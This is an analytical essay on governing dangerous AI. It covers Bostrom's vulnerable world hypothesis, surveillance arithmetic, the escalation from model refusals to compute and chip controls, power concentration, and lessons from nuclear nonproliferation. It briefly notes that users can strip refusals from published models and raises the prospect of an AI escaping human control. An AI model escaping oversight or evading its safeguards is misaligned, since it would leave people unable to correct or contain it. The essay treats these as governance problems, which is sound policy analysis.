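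Bostrom estimates that even persuading half of all would-be destroyers to change their minds would reduce the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization. A new weapon might let one person kill a million people, a billion or everyone, and Bostrom treats each power of ten as roughly equally likely. If the number of attackers needed could fall anywhere across four powers of ten, halving the number of attackers, a change of 0.3 powers of ten (the logarithm of 2), would prevent disaster in 0.3 ÷ 4, or about 7.5%, of cases.

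That leaves policing and global governance. To show how far policing might go, Bostrom imagines a world where everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones around their neck. AI analyses the recordings and passes anything suspicious to human officers. At $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1% of the world's economic output. But it would take years to build, and a dangerous discovery might give only days of warning. States could therefore build the system early and leave it mostly unused, but he admits that this "turnkey totalitarianism" would be risky even if nobody intended to activate it.

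### What Bostrom does and doesn't endorse

Bostrom describes the neck device without recommending it. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He calls the protection that policing and global governance could offer a "pro tanto" reason to strengthen them, meaning a reason that others could outweigh. He explicitly offers no judgement on whether they should be strengthened overall.

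The powers Bostrom has in mind are also narrow. Police would need to suppress only acts that nearly everyone condemns, and global institutions would need to settle only disputes that could devastate civilization. But his argument doesn't require those institutions to be legitimate. He accepts that, in theory, one superpower would be enough if it could impose emergency measures on everyone else.

He suggests that reformers might start with partial measures, such as background checks in some biology laboratories and better tracking of key materials. These would protect only against particular black balls, and perhaps only for a time.

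### How reliable the protection has to be

The case for such extreme policing rests on simple arithmetic. If people make n attempts a year at mass destruction and the authorities stop a share s of them, then

expected successes per year = n × (1 − s)

Suppose a society will tolerate an average of one success a century, or 0.01 a year. With 10 attempts a year, the authorities can miss 0.01 ÷ 10, or 0.1%, so they must stop 99.9%. With 1,000 attempts a year, they must stop 99.999%. If they still stopped only 99.9%, one attempt a year would succeed on average.

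The number of attempts depends on how many people are capable of making one. Bostrom thinks it is plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. The table assumes that one person in a million does, and that each of them makes one attempt a year.

| People able to cause mass destruction | Attempts per year | Share the authorities must stop |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | None |
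| 100,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.9% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 99.999% |

When a technology is new and only 10,000 specialists can use it, careful hiring may be enough. As it gets easier to use, the authorities have to watch more people and catch a larger share of the plots. In the last row, they must monitor a billion people, all but 1,000 of whom are harmless. If they wrongly accused one in 10,000 of the harmless people each year, they would accuse about 100 innocent people for every real plotter. Bostrom thinks the public would probably support locking people up at that ratio after bombs had destroyed a few great cities.

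The number of developers matters when they are well-meaning too. Suppose each of 20 AI developers has a 1% chance each year of releasing something disastrous by misjudging its safety. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. With 200 developers it is 87%. So even a regulator that trusts every developer has a reason to want fewer of them.

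Far fewer attacks need to be stopped when the successful ones are survivable. Online fraud, for example, doesn't require a 99.999% prevention rate. Defensive technology can make more attacks survivable, and so reduce the need for surveillance. If vaccines and clean air meant that only one successful release of a virus in 100 became a catastrophe, the authorities facing 1,000 attempts a year could stop 99.9% of them instead of 99.999% and leave people equally safe.

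### Do enough people want mass destruction?

The least certain number in the table is the attempt rate of one in a million. People can already do great harm with cars, fires and poisons, but very few try to kill as many strangers as they can. Many terrorists also have political aims that the end of civilization wouldn't serve. If the true rate is one in 100 million, a billion capable people would make only 10 attempts a year, and stopping 99.9% of them would be enough.

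Bostrom's best evidence on the other side is that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons. If a single release could kill billions, even one such group would be an unacceptable risk. But disagreement about the size of the apocalyptic residual still matters. The reasoning that puts the benefit of halving it at 7.5% also implies that a hundredfold reduction could prevent disaster in up to half of cases.

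Surveillance might also increase the number of people who want to destroy civilization. The astronomer Milan Ćirković makes this argument in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a reply to Bostrom. He describes a vicious circle in which expanding surveillance leads to creeping totalitarianism, which radicalises more people and so seems to justify more surveillance. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth.

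A novel is weak evidence about how often this happens. By the formula, if surveillance raises the share of plots stopped from 99% to 99.9%, it would have to make attempts more than ten times as common for more plots to succeed. That seems unlikely in a democracy with strong courts, though perhaps less so under a brutal regime.

Radicalisation is only one way surveillance could backfire. Bostrom accepts that surveillance could also help despots put down rebellions, and that a world government in the wrong hands might never allow political progress again. He replies that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a much worse one begun in a panic. That is possible, but only if later governments also run the project carefully.

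### Is the world vulnerable at all?

Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, takes the hypothesis seriously. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), he imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Fire would be unknown there. But someone who understood the chemistry could start a fire with a little oxygen and an intense spark, and it might spread across the planet. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, but the example shows how people could be unaware of an easy means of destruction until they understood more science.

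He also sets out a rough opposite, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that such capabilities are extremely unlikely to appear even if governance stays as weak as it is now. No ordinary experiment could decide between the two, because they concern every technology people might ever invent. Nielsen adds that an invention's danger depends on the technologies and institutions around it. Fire, for example, is much less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant materials, firefighters and building laws. A ball's colour can therefore change after someone draws it, so the urn is a poor guide to how much policing a society will need.

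Nielsen is extremely reluctant to accept Bostrom's surveillance and suspects there are alternatives, but he doesn't say which is most promising. Tabarrok (2022) argues in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* that fast, broad technological progress can reduce the danger, because it also produces protective inventions sooner. But an invention protects people only once they install it, and germicidal lamps have spread very slowly.

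Ćirković proposes mapping possible technologies in advance, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, so that researchers could avoid the dangerous branches. But attackers could use a good map to find those same branches. Nielsen notes that merely naming a dangerous technology can help bring it about, and that early warnings about AI seem to have inspired some founders of the leading AI companies.

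### From refusals to home computers

Governments could adopt intrusive AI controls gradually, without anyone proposing neck cameras, because each gap in a mild measure is an argument for a harsher one. For example, users can remove the refusals from a published model, so a government might ban publication. If foreign companies keep publishing, it might try to control the chips they train on. If better algorithms then let people train dangerous models on fewer chips, it might limit what ordinary computers can do.

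Moving from refusals to a publication ban makes sense only if defenders can't use the time that refusals give them. That is more likely with models that could help someone make a virus than with models that are good at hacking, because buildings take longer to protect than software. But the government could limit the ban to models that fail a biological test.

The case for moving on to chip control depends on foreign governments not restraining their own companies. China's proposed export controls suggest that its government might do so, for its own reasons. An agreement between Washington and Beijing to withhold certain models would be much less intrusive than monitoring every data centre, although a company in a third country could still undermine it.

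Limits on home computers are harder to do without if algorithms keep improving. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, discussed this problem in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* in March 2026. He calculates that if the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling almost threefold a year, a rogue developer with 10% of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with 1% would take about four and a half years. He expects progress to slow during a pause, but notes that AI could speed it up by doing the research.

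Regulators could respond by lowering the permitted amount of compute or by policing research on algorithms. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition that controlled only compute could be reasonably confident of preventing disaster for at least a few years. A short pause could therefore end before the rules extended to home computers, if people used the time to build defences or make AI safer. A pause of several decades would probably require rules that covered home computers too.

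A deadline can also lead governments to escalate sooner. Barnett examines how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI. Officials who expect this have a reason to adopt strong controls while they still can.

None of these steps is automatic, but even a mild measure carries some risk of leading to harsher ones. Suppose a government that has taken one step has a 60% chance of taking the next. If it starts with refusals, the chance that it eventually limits home computers is 0.6³, or about 22%. Once it has banned publication, the chance is 36%. A publication ban's coerciveness rating should account for that risk.

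### When restraint concentrates power

Carlsmith supports efforts to restrain AI development when safety requires it, but concentration of power is one of his central worries. He doesn't think every kind of restraint concentrates power. A company that drops out of the AI race gains no power over anyone. A national regulator can approve models without building any, just as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without making them.

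The problem is worse between rival countries, particularly if they want to resume AI development once it is safe. Someone has to decide when an American model is safe enough to build, which may require examining technical secrets that the United States would expect China to copy. The countries could share all their secrets, which would move them towards a single project, or one country could become powerful enough to impose the rules on everyone else. Either way, fewer people would control the most advanced AI.

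Policing research on algorithms would be even worse, because a secret research team could work almost anywhere, while data centres are large and few. Carlsmith says that being highly confident no such team exists would take surveillance "much scarier" than effective control of chips requires.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) reaches a compatible judgement in a table that rates strategies on four dangers. It rates an internationally coordinated halt as low-risk for loss of control, misuse and war, but medium-risk for "bad lock-in", a harmful situation that nobody can later undo.

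Unrestrained development can concentrate power too. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), warns that governments could use AI for mass surveillance and police-state oppression. Carlsmith agrees that slower development might give countries time to protect their checks and balances, but he doesn't try to settle whether restraint makes dangerous concentrations of power more or less likely overall.

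Restraint may also need less force than people assume. Carlsmith gives an example in which there is a 50% chance of extinction if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If your rival is racing, you have a reason to race too. But if your rival is holding back, racing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, so you may well prefer to hold back. Both countries would then need good evidence about each other's behaviour more than they would need threats. Mutual restraint fails if either government doesn't believe in the danger, because that government would race whatever the other did.

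### How selection can create a false trade-off

If sturdy proposals do tend to be more coercive, the cause may be how people choose which proposals to discuss rather than sturdiness itself.

Suppose that policy experts think of 100 proposals, spread evenly over the four combinations of the two failures.

| | Not coercive | Coercive |
|---|---|---|
| **Fragile** | 25 | 25 |
| **Sturdy** | 25 | 25 |

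At this point the two traits are unrelated, since half of the sturdy proposals are coercive and so are half of the fragile ones. Now the experts discard the 25 that are both fragile and coercive, because nobody wants a measure that takes away liberty and doesn't work. Half of the 50 remaining sturdy proposals are coercive, but none of the 25 remaining fragile ones are. Although no proposal has changed, the correlation between sturdiness and coerciveness has risen from 0 to 0.5.

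Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox. The effect can become stronger if people also stop arguing about the best proposals. Few people write essays about repairing hospital software, for example, because almost everyone agrees that it is a good idea. If the 25 proposals that are sturdy and not coercive also drop out of the debate, every sturdy proposal left is coercive and no fragile one is, so someone who followed only the debate would see a perfect trade-off.

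Real selection is much less tidy, since governments sometimes adopt measures with both faults, such as the Clipper chip. To check whether a trade-off is real, an analyst can ask whether making a particular measure sturdier would also make it more coercive. Lowering a compute threshold every year makes the rule last longer but also brings universities and small firms under it, so that trade-off is real. Replacing a hospital's software with a formally verified version makes it harder to attack without giving anyone new power.

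## Why coercive measures may break more easily, and whether design can reduce both failures

Some critics of strict AI controls reject the idea of a trade-off and argue that centralized power makes protection more fragile. They give several reasons, some much better supported than others.

### A single chokepoint

A policy that restricts powerful AI to a few actors can fail all at once. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it stops protecting people if somebody leaks a model's weights or an adversary learns to train its own. They later compared it to a dam. One breakthrough that makes training cheaper could break it, and the damage would be greater if nobody had built other defences.

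Suppose a country faces 100 serious cyberattacks a year and relies entirely on restricting AI. If the restriction prevents 95 of them, the country suffers five a year until the restriction breaks and 100 a year afterwards. A neighbour restricts nothing but has defences that stop 70, so it suffers 30 a year. Over ten years, the first country suffers fewer attacks only if its restriction lasts at least 7.4 years. The restriction is dangerous in this example only because the first country has no other protection. A country with both measures would suffer 1.5 attacks a year at first and 30 a year after the restriction broke.

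Restriction can also make the remaining models better targets. If many products run on the same model, an attacker who finds one flaw can use it against all of them, as worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. And if only a few companies can build leading models, only their own researchers have the deep access that safety research needs.

Supporters of nonproliferation reply that it doesn't have to rely on one barrier. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, calls for several defences against terrorists who want AI. The policy researcher Helen Toner lists the three they propose in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*: tracking advanced chips, locking down models' weights, and adding safeguards to the models. These would help against a thief, but all three would fail together if a developer trained an equally capable model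 on a few untracked chips and published it. Locking down other models' weights wouldn't stop anyone from using the published one, and users could remove any safeguards it had.

Narayanan and Kapoor's further claim, that nonproliferation draws attention away from other defences, is harder to support. Bengio and colleagues describe current resilience efforts as uneven and largely untested, but governments neglected hospital software and pandemic defences long before they restricted AI. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves put much of the blame on the federal government's accumulated procedures and veto points.

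### Danger at the centre

Vitalik Buterin draws his examples of dangerous central authority from COVID-19. He says that research funded by major governments may have started the pandemic, and that the World Health Organization (WHO) didn't acknowledge for years that the virus was airborne. The origin of the pandemic is still disputed, so the WHO example is better.

Centralization can spread one error to everyone. If 50 health agencies each have an independent 20% chance of making a mistake, about ten will make it, and people can compare those agencies' results with the other forty's. If all 50 follow one central body with the same 20% chance of error, there is a 20% chance that they are all wrong and nobody has other results to compare with theirs.

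A central office is also a more valuable target for capture, but local offices can be easier to capture. During China's campaign against air pollution after 2013, local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their industries by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors. They stopped only when Beijing sent its own inspectors. Central power made the pollution controls sturdier in this case because the people with the strongest reason to cheat were local.

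### Evasion and backlash

American Prohibition is the standard warning about rules that too many people resent. Its supporters put the ban on alcohol in the Constitution, where a law is about the hardest to repeal. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated in 1991 that drinking fell to about 30% of its earlier level when the ban began, then recovered to 60 or 70% within several years as people found other suppliers. The country repealed the amendment in 1933, less than fourteen years after the ban took effect.

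Compulsion doesn't always end this way. In the early 1980s, about one in seven Americans in the front seats of cars wore a seat belt. States then made wearing one compulsory, and about nine in ten now do. The law required little of people, and most came to accept the reason for it.

Acceptance seems to matter for AI rules too. Narayanan and Kapoor say that many scholars who opposed California's SB 1047 thought the government was exceeding its legitimate authority, because its reasons didn't convince anyone who rejected the bill's premises. Yet the bill was fairly mild, since it mainly required developers of very expensive models to test them and take reasonable care. A mild rule with an unconvincing justification can provoke more opposition than a stricter rule that people understand.

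### What planners can't see

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott argued that large state plans often fail because officials simplify what they govern until they can count it, and lose the practical knowledge of local people. One of his examples is German forestry. From the late eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony replaced mixed woodland with straight rows of a single species, cleared the undergrowth and could predict the timber yield from a table. The first crop grew very well, but the second often grew poorly because the old forest had built up the soil and the new one was depleting it. Since trees take decades to grow, nobody noticed the mistake for about a century.

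AI rules can go wrong in the same way, but much faster. Buterin says that laws and central plans tend to be "overfitted" to the situation in which officials wrote them. His example is SB 1047's cost threshold, which looked outdated once the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for $6 million. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise laws that label a whole field, such as insurance, "high-risk". An insurer may use AI to decide who gets a payment or to read scanned forms, and a rule written for payment decisions also burdens the form reading.

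Scott's argument applies much less to narrow rules about simple things. Officials need little local knowledge to count chips in a data centre, but they need a great deal to decide which uses of AI in a hospital are dangerous.

### Why nuclear controls have lasted

The nuclear non-proliferation regime is coercive but has lasted, which suggests that coercive measures don't generally break easily. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, and in 2024 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applied safeguards in 190 states to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

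Coercion deserves some of the credit. Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that sanctions look useless because they have their main effect as a threat, before anyone imposes them. Since the late 1970s, that threat has deterred governments that depended on the United States from starting weapons programmes. Those that went ahead were isolated regimes that sanctions couldn't hurt much. If the threat deterred 18 of 20 interested governments and the other two built bombs despite sanctions, a count of only the sanctions imposed would show nothing but failures.

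But the superpowers could not have coerced everyone. Coe and Vaynman (2015) used game theory to model how the nuclear nonproliferation regime began and how states enforce it. They concluded that the United States and the Soviet Union had to work together to force some states to comply, and could manage this only because most others complied voluntarily. Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, similarly describes a mix of threats and bribes.

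The third cause is physical, since a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium. An AI treaty would get less help from physical limits, so it would need more consent or more coercion. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that safeguards modelled on nuclear safeguards are no longer enough, because capable models now run on local hardware where nobody can detect misuse. The physical limits on nuclear weapons may also weaken. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) warns that 3D printing of centrifuge parts and AI-guided enrichment could help states build weapons faster.

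The consent is also weakening. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* says that great-power rivalry is eroding the cooperation the regime depended on. In 2026, the treaty's review conference ended without an agreed final document for the third time in a row, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* reports that the American delegation insisted on criticising Iran and that Iran refused to accept this. The treaty is still in force.

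Historians disagree about why the superpowers cooperated. In a roundtable published by the scholarly forum H-Diplo/ISSF, Nuti objects that Coe and Vaynman pay too little attention to the wider context, including Soviet fears of a nuclear-armed West Germany and each superpower's ability to destroy the other. If Nuti is right, Washington and Beijing may not cooperate closely on AI until both feel similarly vulnerable.

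### When force ends the inspections

Recent events in Iran show how coercion can undermine the rest of a nonproliferation regime. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities, and the IAEA stopped its verification work in the country when the attacks began (IAEA, 2025). Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but seventeen months later Iran still hadn't let inspectors return to the bombed sites.

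Inspectors have therefore lost track of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which they should normally check every month. According to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026), the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The IAEA also doesn't know the exact location of a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran says it won't discuss monitoring while the American president threatens more attacks.

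The strikes reduced Iran's ability to enrich uranium, so they may have delayed a bomb. But they also left inspectors knowing much less about Iran's nuclear programme. A government that bombed a rival's data centres under an AI treaty would take the same risk, and a copy of a model's weights is far easier to hide than 440 kilograms of uranium.

Threats also work badly unless the target believes that complying will end the punishment. Miller (2019) recommends that governments make relief from sanctions prompt and meaningful once a country agrees to a bargain. That is hard when the next president may cancel the bargain. A review in another H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable cites Trump's rejection of the Iran deal as a sign of how tempting it is to abandon a commitment made by the other political party.

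### When the power lasts and the protection doesn't

The critics' arguments concern how long a measure protects people, which can differ greatly from how long its powers last. Soviet collective farms, another of Scott's examples, produced food poorly but lasted about sixty years because they let the state control the harvest and the peasants.

Democracies can keep ineffective powers too. From 2006, a secret American court approved the bulk collection of phone records under section 215 of the Patriot Act. In 2014, with the programme still running, a federal oversight board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation.

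Conversely, an agreement can last while giving inspectors little power and everyone else little assurance. The IAEA had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states in June 2025, but it could no longer reach a conclusion about some of them because their agreements used an outdated text that limits its checks.

Officials may keep the powers a coercive AI measure gives them even if the measure fails, so a prediction that it will fail shouldn't reassure its opponents. The worst result is a measure whose protection breaks easily but whose powers last, and lawmakers can address both problems.

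### Inspecting a few firms

Choosing a better target for a rule can improve both ratings. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating companies that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research or compute, perhaps five to ten firms in the United States. Inspectors would not need to monitor ordinary users, and the rules could cover dangers that tests of a finished model miss, such as an employee sabotaging a safety system.

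The rule would also keep working if companies changed how they build AI. In September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by computing for longer on each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it was almost certainly trained with too little compute for the bill to cover it. A rule based on spending would have covered OpenAI whatever method it used.

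The weakness of this approach is that it doesn't cover small companies. As with compute thresholds, this matters little if a government wants to monitor the most advanced AI, but it matters a lot if the government wants to keep everyone from getting AI with a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox. Toner compares that task to controlling nuclear bombs if making one took less and less uranium, until officials had to monitor anyone with a large plot of land because soil contains traces of uranium.

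Inspecting a few firms therefore works much better against the danger of losing control of the most advanced AI than against misuse. But it also gives governments latent power. If most people get their AI from five companies, a government that can pressure those five can influence what everyone else is able to do. Published rules and a right of appeal matter more when there are so few companies to pressure.

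### Several regulators

Narayanan and Kapoor favor having several regulators, ideally competing with each other, so that no single agency's mistake or capture decides everything. The effect depends on how the regulators' decisions combine.

If a developer can choose its regulator, it will probably choose the most lenient. Suppose each of three agencies has an independent 20% chance of being too lax. The chance that at least one is too lax is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, so being able to choose among them more than doubles a careless developer's chance of finding a lax regulator. In 2007, for example, the American mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency. The office also supervised Washington Mutual, whose collapse in 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history. Congress later abolished the office.

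If every agency has to approve a model, the strictest one decides, and a single hostile agency can block a release. The same problem arises when a chip needs every signature to keep running.

A better arrangement gives the agencies different powers. One agency could test models and publish the results, while another decided whether to restrict the models. The deciding agency couldn't easily invent a danger, because the testing agency would have published contrary evidence, and the testing agency couldn't punish anyone. The drawback is slower action, which matters most in an emergency.

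### Checks that reveal little

Good verification can lower coerciveness by showing an inspector almost nothing except whether someone followed a rule. The jointly verified data centre that Harack and colleagues propose could check fingerprints of data from either security features already built into some AI chips or new devices on a data centre's network.

The two methods could run side by side. They depend on different hardware, so a flaw that defeated one wouldn't necessarily defeat the other. Adding a second method could therefore make the protection sturdier without revealing much more. Harack and colleagues admit nobody yet knows how difficult or expensive it would be to install the network devices widely. They also expect severe political problems with checking AI in mobile weapons, since armies won't want rivals to examine them.

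Protecting privacy makes verification more fragile, because a system that answers only agreed questions can't reveal something that nobody thought to ask about. In 2003, IAEA inspectors in Iran took swabs from surfaces and found particles of highly enriched uranium that Iran hadn't declared. An AI inspector who receives only "yes" or "no" is less likely to make such a discovery. A treaty could allow a small number of more intrusive inspections each year, so that cheats would have to worry about unexpected questions but most users would keep their privacy.

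### Expiry dates and courts

A power with an expiry date ends unless legislators renew it, instead of continuing until they repeal it. This lowers coerciveness but makes the protection more fragile. If a law expires every three years and has an 80% chance of renewal each time, it has only a 51% chance of lasting twelve years, because it has to be renewed three times.

Legislators can reduce this drawback by putting expiry dates only on the coercive parts of a law. A power to block models might lapse after three years, while funding to secure hospitals, which threatens nobody, would continue.

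Section 215 shows that expiry dates don't work by themselves. It was originally due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress repeatedly extended it while the public knew nothing about the bulk collection of phone records. A deadline led to reform only after Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013. The section lapsed on 1 June 2015, and the next day Congress passed a law that ended the bulk collection. An expiry date for an AI power should therefore come with a public report on how officials have used the power and what harm it has prevented.

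Courts also need information, and the secret court that approved the phone programme normally heard only from the government. When civil liberties lawyers challenged the programme in an ordinary court, appeal judges ruled in May 2015 that the law had never authorised it. Court rulings also helped to end the encryption controls of the 1990s. In both cases, judges restrained the government after people outside it were able to argue against it.

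Judges can also mistakenly allow the release of a dangerous model. If an agency correctly blocks 20 models a year and courts wrongly overturn 5% of those decisions, one dangerous model a year would reach the public. The agency can return with better evidence and have the model withdrawn if it runs only on the company's servers, but nobody can recall published weights. A court could therefore let a company host a model during an appeal but keep the block on publishing its weights until the appeal ends, provided the court decides quickly.

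### Using a fragile measure to buy time

A measure that will soon break can still be useful if people use the time before it breaks to build something that lasts. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that restricting AI becomes less feasible as more developers can build it, and that restrictions also block beneficial uses. They want societies to adapt as well, by reducing the harm an AI capability does once it has spread.

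Toner turns this into a sequence in which governments and companies use the adaptation buffer to prepare for a dangerous ability before attackers get it. They can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases or by forecasting the ability sooner. Forecasting is less coercive because it restricts nobody.

The value of the extra time depends on how quickly people use it. The table extends the hospital patching example to longer buffers and slower work, and shows the share of organisations still exposed when attackers get the ability.

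| Share protected each month | 6-month buffer | 12-month buffer | 24-month buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% exposed | 7% exposed | 0.5% exposed |
| 10% | 53% exposed | 28% exposed | 8% exposed |
| 2% | 89% exposed | 78% exposed | 62% exposed |

With a six-month buffer, doubling the monthly rate from 10% to 20% helps about as much as doubling the buffer to a year. A government could therefore pay technicians to install patches instead of restricting AI for longer, and get a similar result with less coercion. At 2% a month, which might be realistic for fitting air filters in buildings, even a two-year buffer leaves most people exposed. Short restrictions therefore work poorly against that kind of danger unless governments can greatly speed up the work.

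The sequence also requires defenders to know what is coming and have the means to act on it. Hospitals get no warning if the restriction is secret, and even with a warning, a hospital that can't afford repairs stays vulnerable. Toner also worries that the buffer could vanish suddenly if someone discovers a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Attackers would then have the new ability on the day defenders learned of it. She is pessimistic about how society would cope if several such threats arrived within a few years.

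She limits her argument to misuse. People have long adapted to criminals using new tools, but they have never lived with machines more capable than themselves. If an AI escaped human control, it might be too late for better defences to help. Restrictions meant to prevent such an escape would have to hold until researchers knew how to make these systems safe, which could take much longer than repairing software.

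A temporary restriction can also become permanent if the defences are late. Officials who want to keep their powers would then benefit from neglecting the hospitals, because every unprotected hospital would be a reason for another extension. Legislators could weaken that incentive by giving the defence budget to a different agency, publishing the number of hospitals still exposed, and requiring a larger majority for each renewal. Requiring a larger majority would make the restriction more fragile, so it makes sense only where the defences can realistically be ready in time.
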